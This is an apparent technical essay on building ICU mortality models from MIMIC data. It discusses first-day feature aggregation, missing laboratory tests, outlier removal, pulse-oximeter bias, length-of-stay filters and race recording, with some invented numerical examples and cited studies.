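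None of the windows includes the heart rate of 131 at hour 27. A model that predicts at hour 24 cannot use this reading, even if it is a sign that the patient is getting worse again.

### What aggregation loses

The minimum, maximum and mean do not capture the order of measurements. If the six heart rates in the first window rose from 84 to 134 instead of falling from 134 to 84, all three values would stay the same. The model would therefore receive identical rows for a patient who is deteriorating and one who is recovering.

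Adding the first and last values, as Karim and colleagues did, is a simple way to capture the direction of change. A fitted slope also does this and depends less on two individual readings. *MIMIC-Extract* (2019), a data pipeline for MIMIC-III, favoured new predictions every hour over a single one after 24 hours. It also left a gap between the last measurement and the outcome to limit leakage. Without such a gap, some of the deaths a model predicts correctly will be those of patients who were already visibly dying at hour 24.

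The mean is also flawed because it gives every reading equal weight, however much time the reading covers. Nurses chart more often when a patient is unstable, so the script's mean partly reflects how closely staff were monitoring the patient. Suppose a patient's heart rate is 130 for two hours, charted every 15 minutes, and then 80 for 22 hours, charted hourly. The mean of the 30 readings is (8 × 130 + 22 × 80)/30 = 93, but the average over time is (2 × 130 + 22 × 80)/24 = 84.

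Minimums and maximums depend even more on the number of readings. If each reading has a 1% chance of being falsely low, because of a loose sensor for example, the chance of at least one such reading among n readings is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 21% for 24 readings and 62% for 96. Closely monitored patients will therefore have more extreme minimums than equally sick patients with fewer readings.

Vital signs should also be interpreted alongside treatment. A mean blood pressure of 65 mmHg is mildly low in a patient without medication, but it is a sign of severe shock in a patient on a high dose of noradrenaline, a drug that tightens the blood vessels. Similarly, an oxygen saturation of 95% is more worrying in a patient on a ventilator delivering 80% oxygen than in one breathing ordinary air. The model therefore needs features for drug doses, ventilation and inspired oxygen, cut off at the same hour as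 the other features.

Short stays also distort totals. The urine script adds up the output staff charted between admission and hour 24, without adjusting for time spent in the ICU. A patient who passes 350 mL in eight hours and then leaves or dies has produced urine at a normal rate. But APS III gives 15 points, its maximum for urine, to any total below 400 mL, so the short stay looks like kidney failure. Dividing the total by the hours observed removes this error. A patient with no charted urine gets a missing value, even if none was charted because the kidneys had stopped working.

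### What "worst value" scoring assumes

For laboratory tests such as bilirubin, which signals liver trouble when it rises, the worst value of the day is the highest. Heart rate and blood pressure are dangerous when too high or too low, so a severity score needs a rule for choosing between the day's highest and lowest values.

The APS III script scores the value furthest from a fixed normal point, which is 75 for heart rate and 90 for mean blood pressure. If a patient's mean pressure falls to 55 and later reaches 130 after treatment, the script scores the 130, because it is 40 away from normal and the 55 is only 35 away. The 130 earns 9 points, while the 55 would have earned 15. The script treats equal distances above and below normal as equally bad, although the score's points table can assign them different points.

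Worst-value scoring also treats five minutes at a blood pressure of 55 the same as five hours. It assumes that the extreme value is real, though a single reading among a hundred may be an error.

A machine-learning model can receive both the minimum and the maximum and learn how much each matters, so it doesn't need to copy the severity score's rule. But a study that uses a severity score as a comparison has to follow the published definition, including any odd choices. Otherwise, the new model may appear better only because the score was computed incorrectly.

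### Tests nobody ordered

Nearly every ICU patient has a recorded heart rate. Far fewer have a bilirubin or lactate (a marker of poor blood flow) result, because a doctor has to decide to order those tests. A missing result is therefore information about the patient, since it usually means nobody was worried about the problem the test detects.

*Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined 272 laboratory tests at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of them, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with survival three years later, regardless of the result. In 118 of the 174 tests where the comparison was possible, the timing of the orders predicted survival better than the results did.

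Severity scores usually count a missing test as normal. In a 2026 validation of SOFA-2, the revised SOFA score, 58% of patients lacked the liver component and received 0 points for it. This is probably right for most of them, since doctors tend to test the liver when they suspect a problem. But these patients' scores covered at most five of the six organs, and any liver failure that staff had not noticed was scored as normal liver function.

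The MIMIC scripts often make the same assumption. In the script for MELD, a score for liver disease, a missing bilirubin contributes as much as a normal one. When a component of the coma scale is missing, the coma-scale script searches for a recent earlier value and gives full marks if it finds none. In the copied version, that search could never succeed because it required the earlier entry to come more than six hours after the later one. A patient with closed eyes and no other entry would score 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, even if an entry from an hour earlier showed deep coma. Version 2.2.0 of the code fixed the matching.

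Patients with a breathing tube cannot speak, and the script gives them a Glasgow Coma Scale total of 15, the score for full alertness. It follows the SAPS II convention of using a sedated patient's score from before sedation, but that score isn't available, so the script assumes it was 15. As a result, some of the most deeply unconscious patients in the ICU are recorded as fully alert.

For a new model, the analyst can choose how to fill the gaps. Suppose 1,000 invented patients fall into three groups:

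| Bilirubin | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not measured | 600 | 48 | 8% |
| Measured and normal | 300 | 45 | 15% |
| Measured and high | 100 | 35 | 35% |

**Filling with a normal value** merges the 600 patients without a test with the 300 whose result was normal. A model that uses only bilirubin will then give all 900 a risk of 93/900, or 10.3%. That is too high for the untested patients and too low for those whose doctors were worried enough to order a test. The method is transparent and easy to use at the bedside, and it suits a score that has to be calculated on paper.

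**Filling with the median** of the measured patients often introduces bias. Doctors order the test for sicker patients, so the median may itself be abnormal. Using it would then make 600 people who probably have no liver problem look as if they had a mild one. An analyst who uses the median has to compute it from the training set alone, or information from the test patients leaks into training.

**Multiple imputation** predicts each missing value from the patient's other measurements and adds random variation, to avoid false precision. The analyst repeats this m times, fits the model to each completed dataset and averages the results. If Q_j is a coefficient from dataset j and U_j its variance, the combined estimate is the mean of the Q_j, with total variance

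T = Ū + (1 + 1/m)B,

where Ū is the average of the U_j and B is the variance of the Q_j between datasets. The second term is the added uncertainty from not knowing the missing values.

This is the best of these methods for estimating how strongly bilirubin is related to death. But it usually assumes that, given the other measurements, the chance that a test is missing doesn't depend on its unseen result. That assumption fails if a doctor orders the test because the patient's skin looks yellow, since skin colour isn't among the features. Statisticians normally include the outcome when they impute data for a study of causes or associations, but a prediction model is used before the outcome is known, so using the outcome to impute test patients' data is leakage.

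**A missing-value flag** is an extra column that equals 1 if nobody ran the test. Together with any fixed filling value, it lets the model recover all three death rates in the table. XGBoost can do much the same without a flag, because at each split in a tree it learns which branch patients with a missing value should follow.

The flag helps prediction because it reflects doctors' ordering habits, but those habits differ between hospitals. If a hospital started testing everyone's bilirubin on admission, its patients' predicted risks would change even though their health had not. The flag is usually worth including in a model that will stay in one hospital. A team that hopes to use the model elsewhere should train it with and without the flags to see how much its accuracy depends on them.

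Extraction errors, such as the wrong laboratory codes in version 3.0, are worth ruling out first because no imputation method can correct them.

### Outlier removal and the sickest patients

Impossible values and extreme values need different treatment. A potassium of 300 is a typing error, whereas a lactate of 18 is rare but occurs in patients with severe shock.

One 2024 study of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, dropped any patient with a value outside the 2nd to 98th percentile, without making this distinction. One absurd value can distort a regression, but percentiles only show how unusual a value is in the dataset. For each continuous measurement, 4% of patients fall outside these limits even if the data contain no errors.

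If the measurements were independent, the rule would keep 0.96ᵏ of patients after checking k measurements, or 66% after ten and 44% after twenty. Real measurements are correlated, so it removes fewer people. But the correlation comes largely from patients with several failing organs, who are extreme on many measurements at once and are therefore likely to be removed.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 sepsis patients die, and the rule removes 300 patients, 105 of whom died. That leaves 95 deaths among 700 patients, so data cleaning alone has lowered mortality from 20% to 13.6%. It has also removed more than half the deaths the model could have learned from. When the model is later used for patients with a lactate of 18, it will have to extrapolate from much milder cases.

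Trimming the lower tail can also do harm. Very low creatinine often reflects a lack of muscle, so dropping the bottom 2% of values removes frail patients. Percentile cutoffs still miss errors in the middle of the range, such as a heart rate of 80 typed into the wrong patient's chart.

The MIMIC scripts handle this better by blanking out only the impossible value and keeping the patient. If extreme but possible values destabilise a regression, the analyst can cap them, for example by treating every lactate above 15 as 15, or take logarithms. Boosted trees rarely need either step because they use only the order of the values. Comparing the death rate before and after any cleaning takes a minute, and a noticeable drop means the cleaning rule has removed sick patients along with the errors.

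### When the measurement itself is biased

Some errors pass range checks because the recorded values look normal. A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger to estimate oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. Skin pigment absorbs some of the light, which can make the device overestimate saturation. An arterial blood sample is more accurate.

*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared pulse oximeter readings with arterial oxygen saturation in ICU patients at 178 US hospitals. When the oximeter showed a reassuring 92% to 96%, arterial saturation was below 88% in 17.0% of cases among Black patients and 6.2% among White patients.

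Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021) studied 87,971 patients, including some from MIMIC-IV, in *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements by Race and Ethnicity*. They counted patients with an arterial saturation below 88% whose oximeter showed 88% or more. About 7% of Black patients had such hidden low oxygen, compared with 5% of White patients. The gap is smaller than in the first study mainly because Wong and colleagues used all patients with paired measurements as the denominator, while the first study used only those with readings in a narrow, reassuring range.

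Both studies used recorded race as a stand-in for skin colour and could only include patients who had an arterial blood test. The direction of the error is well supported, but a correction formula based on race could not give its exact size in any one patient.

A first-day minimum does nothing to remove the error. If the oximeter reads b points too high throughout the day, then

min(x₁ + b, …, xₙ + b) = min(x₁, …, xₙ) + b,

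so the whole error ends up in the feature. Suppose two patients both have a true lowest saturation of 86%. One oximeter reads 1 point too high and the other 5 points, so the rows show minimums of 87% and 91%. The model will treat the second patient as less ill. If most of its training patients had accurate readings, it will tend to underpredict risk for people with darker skin, unless other features make up the difference.

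The error can also affect other values in the patient's row. A doctor is less likely to order an arterial blood gas after a reading of 91% than after one of 87%. The patient with the 91% reading may therefore have no arterial values, and filling those gaps with normal values adds a second reassuring result for the same undetected problem.

Including the lowest arterial saturation as a separate feature helps for patients who have that measurement. The derived tables store it in *so2_min*, next to the oximeter's *spo2_min*. The version of the code matters here too. Before version 2.1.0, the copied script used a small logistic regression on a sample's own values to guess whether an unlabelled sample came from an artery. Since then, it has used the specimen type that the laboratory recorded. Venous blood contains much less oxygen, so a venous sample mistaken for an arterial one would make a healthy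 patient's oxygen look dangerously low.

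## Requiring a minimum length of stay

A summary of the first 24 hours suits patients who spent at least 24 hours in the ICU. In MIMIC-IV, about one patient in five dies or leaves within 24 hours of first entering the ICU, and more than half do so within 48. Many studies therefore keep only stays above a minimum length, which removes both patients who die early and those who recover quickly.

### Why studies set a minimum

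Studies require a minimum length of stay mainly so that every patient has a complete observation window. *XMI-ICU* (2023), a model for heart attack patients, ties the minimum to the prediction time, so a prediction at hour 6 requires a stay of at least 6 hours and one at hour 24 requires at least 24. It also drops every stay under 5 hours to exclude patients who were only passing through the ICU.

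*SurvBench* (Mesinovic and Zhu, 2025) justifies a 24-hour minimum by saying that shorter stays "often represent transfers or administrative artefacts". Some do, but the minimum excludes a fifth of all patients, which is too many to explain this way, and some of them died. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that 369 people in MIMIC-IV died within six hours of their first ICU admission. Requiring a few charted vital signs instead should remove most of the artefacts and keep most of these people.

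Published minimums range from a few hours to two days. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) required 24 hours for training on MIMIC-III, to have more measurements per patient, and 4 hours for testing on eICU, a database from about 200 US hospitals. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023) and *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (Hooman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) required 30 hours for models that use 24 hours of data. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita, 2026) required 48 hours.

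| Minimum | Study | Data used | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | Zhu and colleagues, test on eICU | First 24 hours | Same rule as the APACHE IV and OASIS severity scores; closer to early use |
| 6 hours | Rockenschaub and colleagues, base cohort | Depends on the task | Enough data of adequate quality |
| 24 hours | Karim and colleagues | First 24 hours | The model gives its estimate at hour 24 |
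| 24 hours | Mesinovic and Zhu | First 24 hours | Removes transfers and artefacts |
| 30 hours | Rockenschaub and colleagues, death in the ICU | First 24 hours | Removes patients about to die or leave at hour 24 |
| 30 hours | Hooman and colleagues | First 24 hours | Prevents leakage from the hours before death |
| 48 hours | Uddin and colleagues | First 48 hours | The model gives its estimate at hour 48, as in an earlier benchmark |

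### Who leaves the cohort

Uddin and colleagues' 48-hour rule removed 52% of their patients and about 41% of the hospital deaths. Of 65,366 patients, 34,224 dropped out: 31,292 left the ICU within 48 hours and survived the hospitalisation, 1,994 died in the ICU, 926 left the ICU but died later in the hospital, and 12 had missing data.

Karim and colleagues used the same release and also took each patient's first ICU stay, so their 24-hour cohort fits between the two:

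| Minimum stay | Patients | Hospital deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65,366 | about 7,090 | 10.9% |
| 24 hours | 51,598 | 5,339 | 10.3% |
| 48 hours | 31,142 | about 4,170 | 13.4% |

Mortality first falls slightly and then rises. Roughly 13% of the patients whom the 24-hour rule removes die in hospital, which is more than average. Of those whom the longer minimum removes in addition, only about 6% die, because the second day is when many patients recover enough to move to a ward. (The comparison is approximate, since Karim's team started with 83 fewer patients.)

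In general, suppose a cohort has N patients and D deaths, and the filter removes d patients who die and r who survive. Mortality becomes

(D − d) / (N − d − r),

which is higher than before if d/(d + r), the death rate among the removed patients, is below D/N.

### What a sound filter may use

A sound filter uses only what staff would know when the model makes its prediction. Let t be the prediction time and m the minimum stay, both in hours from ICU admission.

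- If m = t, the cohort contains the patients whom the model could actually score.
- If m < t, it also contains patients who have already died or left.
- If m > t, it leaves out patients because of something that happens after the prediction.

Requiring a stay of at least 24 hours is right for a model that makes its prediction at hour 24 for patients still in the ICU, but not for one used at admission, when nobody knows who will still be there the next day. Its training data would exclude patients who died at hour 10, for example, and an early warning matters most for patients like that.

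Requiring a stay of at least 30 or 48 hours for a prediction made at hour 24 selects patients using information that isn't available until later. If L is the length of the stay in hours, a model trained with a 30-hour minimum estimates P(Y = 1 | x, L ≥ 30). Staff at hour 24 need P(Y = 1 | x, L ≥ 24), because they can't yet tell which patients' stays will end before hour 30.

*Early prediction of sepsis in the ICU* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) predicted sepsis from the first 24 hours of data in MIMIC-III but required a stay of at least 48 hours. This rule guarantees that nobody in the cohort dies between hours 24 and 48, which causes an error statisticians call immortal time bias.

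Selection on the future also occurs in rules that don't look like minimums:

Some papers also set a maximum length of stay. *MIMIC-Extract* keeps only stays shorter than 10 days. *Learning Predictive and Interpretable Timeseries Summaries from ICU Data* (Johnson, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2021) keeps stays of 24 to 72 hours for a prediction at hour 24. At hour 24, nobody knows which patients will stay longer than 72 hours, and those who do often have the most complicated illnesses.

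*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) excludes hospital admissions with more than one ICU stay. If a patient does well for two days, moves to a ward and then returns to the ICU in a crisis, the return removes the whole admission from the cohort.

As a data-quality rule, Rockenschaub and colleagues drop any stay with 12 consecutive hours without a measurement. A gap on day 5 therefore removes a patient from a cohort for predictions made on day 1. Checking for gaps only before the prediction time would avoid this.

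*Early prediction of mortality upon intensive care unit admission* (Yeh, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) calculated length of stay by subtracting dates, and excluded patients discharged on the day of admission or the next day. Its "24-hour" cohort therefore leaves out a patient who stays 46 hours, from 1 a.m. on Monday to 11 p.m. on Tuesday, but includes one who stays 26 hours, from 11 p.m. on Monday to 1 a.m. on Wednesday. Counting dates instead of hours probably explains much of why the rule removed 38.4% of the test admissions, when a strict 24-hour rule removes about a fifth of patients in MIMIC-IV.

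Yeh's team also reports ICU mortality of 17.4% in the 24-hour test set, which can't be right. The full test set had 1,012 ICU deaths, so even if all of them were among the 8,875 admissions left after the exclusion, mortality would be 11.4%. The paper's other counts imply about 8%.

*MILM* (2026), a language model for irregular medical records, uses 24 hours of data for two prediction tasks. To predict death, it requires a stay of at least 24 hours, which is sound. To predict whether a patient will survive and leave within 96 hours, it requires at least 48 hours. That rule is unsound because staff wouldn't know at hour 24 who will stay that long, and it removes the shortest stays from a study of short stays. Both tasks also require at least 64 laboratory results in the first 24 hours. Staff would know that number at hour 24, so the requirement is sound, but it limits the model to patients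 whose doctors order many tests.

Even a correct minimum length of stay can let in patients who died too early, because the recorded end of an ICU stay can come after the death. Karim's team found 171 patients who had died by hour 24 but whose recorded stay lasted at least 24 hours. The code should therefore keep a patient only if neither the death nor the end of the stay comes before hour 24.

Length of stay can also cause leakage when used as a feature. In an audit, Uddin and colleagues found that an earlier version of their model had received the total ICU stay as an input. Among patients who have already stayed 48 hours, longer stays are associated with a higher risk of death, so this input helped the model predict mortality even though it could not have been known at hour 48.

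### The case for a six-hour gap

There is a serious argument for the 30-hour rule. Hooman and colleagues call the six hours between the end of the data and the earliest possible death "critical to prevent temporal label leakage". A patient who dies at hour 26 may have collapsing blood pressure at hour 23, when the staff already expect the death. A model that flags this patient is scored as correct, but its warning tells the staff nothing new and comes too late to help. Excluding such deaths makes the test harder and closer to what a hospital would want from the model.

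But the low blood pressure at hour 23 isn't leakage in the strict sense, because staff could see it at hour 24 and a model in use would receive it. It would be leakage only if the recorded times were wrong, for example if a patient died at hour 23.5 and the record said 24.5. A gap protects against small errors of that kind.

The number of deaths affected also seems small. *MIMIC-IF* (2021), a study of interpretability and fairness on MIMIC-IV, considered the same gap but left it out because 96% of the patients who died had more than 30 hours of measurements before death, so a gap would have affected only about 4% of the deaths.

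Most of the patients removed by a minimum length of stay are getting better, although the rule is meant to remove those who are dying. About 79% of the patients in Karim's starting cohort were still in the ICU at hour 24. Of the 75,652 stays Rockenschaub's team started with, 52,045 (69%) met the 30-hour rule. The cohorts differ, but the comparison suggests that very roughly one stay in ten ends between hours 24 and 30, nearly always because the patient leaves alive.

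A model trained only on stays longer than some minimum above 24 hours will probably overpredict risk for patients who look well at hour 24. Its training data excludes patients with good vital signs who leave soon afterward, but includes those whom doctors kept in the ICU for some other reason. In use, the model has to score both groups.

Two other designs keep the benefit of the gap without this selection. The analyst can end the observation window at hour 18, predict at hour 24, and include everyone still in the ICU at hour 24. No measurement comes from the last six hours of anyone's life, but the model loses six hours of recent data that staff would have. Alternatively, the analyst can use the full 24 hours and report sensitivity separately for deaths before and after hour 30. Separate reporting is usually better, because the model keeps its most recent data and readers can see how much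 of its performance comes from patients who were about to die.

### Patients who die inside the window

A minimum stay shorter than the observation window causes the opposite problem. Suppose a study requires 6 hours in the ICU and takes the worst values from the first 24. If a patient dies at hour 10, those values are recorded as the patient is dying, such as a blood pressure close to zero, a coma score of 3, and a heart rate measured during resuscitation. The model then predicts the death from a record of it. A hospital could never use this prediction, because the values don't yet exist at hour 9 and the 24-hour window ends 14 hours after the death.

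Ellen and colleagues calculated SOFA-2 from the worst values in the first 24 hours, but required a stay of only 6 hours. Zhu and colleagues did the same in their eICU test, with a 4-hour minimum. This is common practice for severity scores, and it is defensible when the score describes completed stays, for instance to compare ICUs. The resulting AUROC is weaker evidence about first-day warnings, because some of the correctly ranked deaths happened before the 24 hours ended.

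An early death can also make a patient look healthier than they were. SOFA-2 counts a missing test as normal, so a patient who dies at hour 7, before the laboratory has measured bilirubin, gets 0 points for the liver.

The size of the effect depends on the window and the outcome. Ismukhamedova and colleagues used a 6-hour window with no minimum stay, so their main cohort includes the 369 people who died within those 6 hours. These people make up 0.6% of the patients but 16.3% of the deaths within 48 hours. When they were removed and the model was retrained, the AUROC for death within 48 hours fell from 0.937 to 0.930. A 24-hour window would contain many more such deaths, so including them would probably inflate the AUROC more.

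### When one rule changes two groups differently

A minimum stay applies equally to everyone, but groups can differ in how many of their patients die early and how many recover fast. Take an invented hospital with two groups of patients and a 24-hour minimum:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All stays | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| All deaths | 880 | 120 |
| Mortality | 9.8% | 12.0% |
| Died before hour 24 | 110 | 40 |
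| Left alive before hour 24 | 1,790 | 60 |
| Stays after the filter | 7,100 | 900 |
| Deaths after the filter | 770 | 80 |
| Mortality after the filter | 10.8% | 8.9% |

Group B has higher mortality than group A before the filter and lower mortality after it. Many of group A's patients might come for a night of observation after planned surgery, so the filter removes mostly healthy people from that group. Group B's patients might arrive late and very ill, so 40 of the 100 patients the filter removes from that group die. The filter removes a third of group B's deaths and an eighth of group A's.

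The filtered figures are right for a model used at hour 24, because B's patients who are still in the ICU then have the lower risk. The figures are misleading as a description of how the hospital's patients fare, or as a test of a model for use at admission.

The filter can also hide a gap in performance between groups. Suppose the model flags 616 deaths in A and 64 in B, which is 80% of the remaining deaths in each group. If we include the deaths that the filter excluded, the model has flagged 70% of all deaths in A and 53% in B.

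MIMIC-IV meets some of the conditions for such a shift. Ellen and colleagues report a median ICU stay of 2.2 days for patients of unknown race and about 1.9 days for the groups with a recorded race. A 48-hour minimum falls between these medians, so it would keep more than half of the patients of unknown race and fewer than half of the others. The proportion of patients with unknown race would therefore rise, even if the analyst had made no decision about race.

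### What happens when a study varies the minimum

Few researchers have varied the minimum stay in a mortality model and reported the results. Ismukhamedova and colleagues come closest. Their model uses structured data from the first 6 hours to predict death in hospital within 30 days of ICU admission:

| Patients | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 9,806 test patients | 0.897 |
| The 9,751 still alive at hour 6 | 0.892 |
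| The same 9,751, after retraining without the early deaths | 0.890 |
| The 7,729 with a stay of at least 24 hours | 0.872 |

The longer minimum lowered the AUROC, even though it gives cleaner data. Patients with short stays are often easy to rank by risk, because those who die within hours usually look extremely ill on arrival and those who leave the next morning usually look well. The 24-hour rule removes many of these easy comparisons and leaves patients who resemble each other more.

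The drop in AUROC from 0.897 to 0.872 is about twice the 0.013 that the team gained by using a neural network instead of logistic regression on the same data. If two papers require different minimum stays, that difference could therefore affect their AUROCs more than their choice of algorithm does. The result comes from one hospital and a 6-hour window, so the size of the drop may differ for a model with 24 hours of data.

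Nobody seems to have published the racial, age or insurance make-up of a MIMIC-IV cohort at several minimum stays. Ellen's team tracked how the make-up of its cohort changed with each exclusion, but its minimum stay was only 6 hours. An analyst could easily produce the missing comparison by counting each group's patients, early deaths and early live discharges at 0, 6, 24 and 48 hours, as in the invented example.

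### Alternatives to a long minimum

A shorter data window allows earlier prediction and excludes fewer patients. Ismukhamedova and colleagues' model reached an AUROC of 0.897 with 6 hours of data, while SAPS II reached 0.793 on the same patients with 24 hours. But late entries matter more in a short window. The team had to leave out about 11% of the bedside measurements from those 6 hours because they reached the system after the window closed. A hospital could also use one model at admission and another at hour 24. Yeh and colleagues built such a pair, with AUROCs of 0.856 and 0.910, but the two figures come from different patients, so they don't measure what the extra day of data adds. The admission model also became outdated quickly, with an AUROC below 0.8 among patients still in the ICU on day 3.

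**Repeated predictions** update the risk every hour or every day as new measurements arrive. A patient who dies at hour 10 can then contribute nine hourly predictions, each based only on earlier data. Prediction times must be set relative to admission, not the outcome. *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction* (Sherman, Gurm and colleagues, 2018) tested both approaches on MIMIC-III. On test data that resembled real use, models trained on examples timed backwards from death or discharge reached an AUROC of 0.831, while models trained on examples timed forwards from admission reached 0.882.

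When a model makes repeated predictions during a stay, patients with long stays supply more examples, so Sherman and colleagues suggest drawing the same number from each admission for training. Studies that use repeated prediction can still exclude short stays. *An interpretable machine learning algorithm enables dynamic 48-hour mortality prediction* divides each stay into 24-hour blocks but excludes the 36.9% of its stays that lasted less than a day.

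**Survival models** estimate when death occurs as well as whether it does. *Real-time Mortality Prediction Using MIMIC-IV ICU Data Via Boosted Nonparametric Hazards* (2021) takes this approach to the first 120 hours of 31,542 ICU stays. In hourly form, such a model estimates hₜ, the probability that a patient who is still in the ICU at the start of hour t dies during that hour. If gₜ is the corresponding probability of leaving alive, the risk of dying in the ICU within H hours is

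Σₜ hₜ · Πₛ₍ₛ<ₜ₎ (1 − hₛ − gₛ), for t = 1 to H.

The product is the probability of still being in the ICU when hour t begins. The formula needs no minimum length of stay, because each patient contributes only the hours they spent in the ICU.

Many survival models leave out gₜ and treat a live discharge as censoring, which ends the patient's follow-up. This can badly distort the risk. Suppose that in every hour 0.1% of the patients present die and 1.5% leave alive. Over 240 hours, the formula gives a risk of death in the ICU of about 6%. Leaving out discharges gives 1 − 0.999²⁴⁰, or 21%, which would be the risk if nobody could leave for ten days. For ICU deaths in MIMIC-IV, Mesinovic and Zhu use a limit of 240 hours and censor patients at discharge, so their pipeline's output does not estimate the chance that a newly admitted patient will die in the ICU.

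Their pipeline also measures time from ICU admission, but its 24-hour minimum removes nearly everyone who died on the first day. A survival model trained on that cohort will estimate a risk of death that is close to zero for 24 hours and then suddenly rises. Measuring time from hour 24 instead fixes this for a model that uses the whole first day of data. Predictions made before hour 24 require a cohort that includes the early deaths, and each prediction may use only the measurements available at the time.

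## Recording race and ethnicity, and excluding patients whose race is unknown

Many studies also drop patients whose race is unknown, usually because they plan to compare how well a model works in different racial groups. In MIMIC-IV, these patients die in the ICU more than twice as often as patients with a recorded race, so excluding them changes the model as well as the comparison. The number excluded depends on how hospital staff filled in the race field and how the analyst groups its values.

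### How MIMIC-IV stores demographic data

Sex and age are in the patients table, which has one row per person. The gender column is M or F, and the MIMIC documentation defines it as "the genotypical sex of the patient". As Barlas points out in *A Critical Look at a Critical Care Dataset* (2025), the hospital can't plausibly have run a genetic test on everyone. The paper that describes the database calls the same column administrative gender. The documentation doesn't explain whether the value comes from identity papers, a form or the admissions clerk's impression of the patient.

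A patient's age at ICU admission is their age in a reference year plus the years since then. Someone who is 60 in the reference year 2150 and enters the ICU in 2153 counts as 63, give or take a year because the database has no birthdays. The database changes every age over 89 to 91, but only in the reference year. A computed age of 92 can therefore mean that the patient is about 92 (88 plus four years) or that they were 90 or older a year earlier (91 plus one). Setting every computed age above 89 to the same value removes this inconsistency.

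MIMIC-IV stores race, language, insurance and marital status in the admissions table, which has one row per hospitalisation. These fields come from the hospital's system for admissions, discharges and transfers and, according to the MIMIC documentation, may change from stay to stay. A change in marital status or insurance is usually real, but a change in race more often means that someone answered or typed something different. One patient is recorded as White, Asian, Other and multiple race at different admissions.

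This makes it easy to count people twice. A script that looks up race by subject_id gets one row for every admission, so a patient with two different labels can be counted in two groups. Looking up race by hadm_id returns only the label from the hospitalisation under study.

Version 3.0 changed two of these fields, according to the release notes by Johnson and colleagues. The language field used to contain a question mark for patients whose main language wasn't English, and now names the language. An old script that treats the question mark as a missing value would mark the language of all those patients as unknown. The developers also expanded the insurance categories to Medicare, Medicaid, private, self-pay, no charge and other.

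The race field has 33 possible labels. Brown BCBI's *Dataset Demographics*, a page from Brown University's biomedical informatics centre, counts the patients with each label among the 223,452 people in version 3.1 who had at least one hospitalisation. Grouped in the usual way, the counts are:

| Group | Labels | Hospital patients |
|---|---|---|
| White | 5, including Russian and Brazilian | 148,345 |
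| Black | 4, including Cape Verdean and Caribbean Island | 28,863 |
| Hispanic | 10, including Puerto Rican and Dominican | 12,018 |
| Asian | 5, including Chinese and Korean | 9,752 |
| Other | Other, American Indian, Pacific Islander, multiple | 10,349 |
| Unknown | Unknown, unable to obtain, declined to answer | 13,018 |
| No obvious group | Portuguese, South American | 1,107 |

The last row is a judgment call, since Brown BCBI's condensed version groups Portuguese patients with Hispanic ones, while other groupings count them as White. Because race and ethnicity share one field, a patient can't be recorded as both White and Hispanic. The broad groups also combine very different patients. The Black group includes 2,357 Cape Verdeans, many of whom may be recent immigrants and may speak little English, as well as African Americans whose families have been in the country for centuries.

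Five-group versions have no row for unknown race, so those 13,018 people must either leave the cohort or join another group.

### Race as a model input

A team can compare a model's performance across racial groups without giving the model race as an input, since the comparison requires only each patient's recorded race, predicted risk and outcome. Whether the model should use race is a separate decision.

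The argument for using it is accuracy. A model without race estimates

P(Y = 1 | x) = Σᵣ P(Y = 1 | x, r) · P(r | x),

which is an average of the risks in each racial group r, weighted by how common the group is among patients with features x. Suppose that at some x the risk is 10% for White patients and 14% for Black patients, and that nine in ten of these patients are White. The model will predict 10.4% for everyone. That is nearly right for the White patients and 3.6 points too low for the Black patients.

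Gaps like this arise when the same measurement means different things in different groups, as with pulse oximeter readings and possibly creatinine. Ellen and colleagues cite several studies in which the original SOFA score overestimated deaths among Black patients, which researchers have attributed partly to racial differences in people's usual creatinine. If a hospital used the score to ration ICU beds in a crisis, it could deny Black patients beds because of this error. A model that included the patient's race could correct for it.

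The main argument against using race as a feature is that it is a poor stand-in for whatever causes the gap. The label doesn't measure skin pigment, muscle mass or poverty, and it can change between two admissions of the same person. Where the cause can be measured, it makes a better feature. For creatinine, the better feature would be the patient's own level when well. MIMIC-IV's table of outpatient and other routine measurements includes earlier estimates of kidney function for many patients. For oxygen, the better feature would be arterial saturation.

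Including race as an input can also hide bad care. Suppose Black patients in an ICU die at a rate of 9% and equally ill White patients at 7%, because the Black patients wait longer for treatment. A model with race predicts 9% for the Black patients, so an auditor who compares predicted with actual deaths finds nothing wrong. A model without race predicts a little over 7% for both groups, so the auditor sees that more Black patients died than predicted. But if the hospital used the model for bedside warnings, the higher prediction would get Black patients earlier attention. Whether to include race therefore depends on how the hospital will use the prediction.

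Leaving race out of the inputs doesn't guarantee that race won't affect the model's predictions, because language, insurance and some laboratory values are associated with it. Leaving it out may also change little. In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of making a MIMIC-IV mortality model fairer, and withholding the demographic inputs changed its balance of errors much less than reweighting the training patients did. Barlas writes that the wider debate has moved over 20 years from whether to consider race towards how to use it.

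If race is an input, "unknown" becomes one of its values, and the model will learn that it predicts death. But MIMIC-IV's admissions table has no timestamp for the race field. If clerks often fill in race on the third or fourth day, when the patient can talk or the family has arrived, then a patient who dies on day 2 stays unknown. In that case "unknown" would partly record the death, which is leakage. Nobody can rule this out from the database, although the longer median stay of patients with unknown race suggests that quick deaths aren't the whole explanation.

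For these reasons, a first-day model is better without race as an input unless the team needs it to correct a specific measurement error that they can't correct directly. Training the model with and without race takes little extra work and shows how much including it changes the results.

### The SOFA-2 validation

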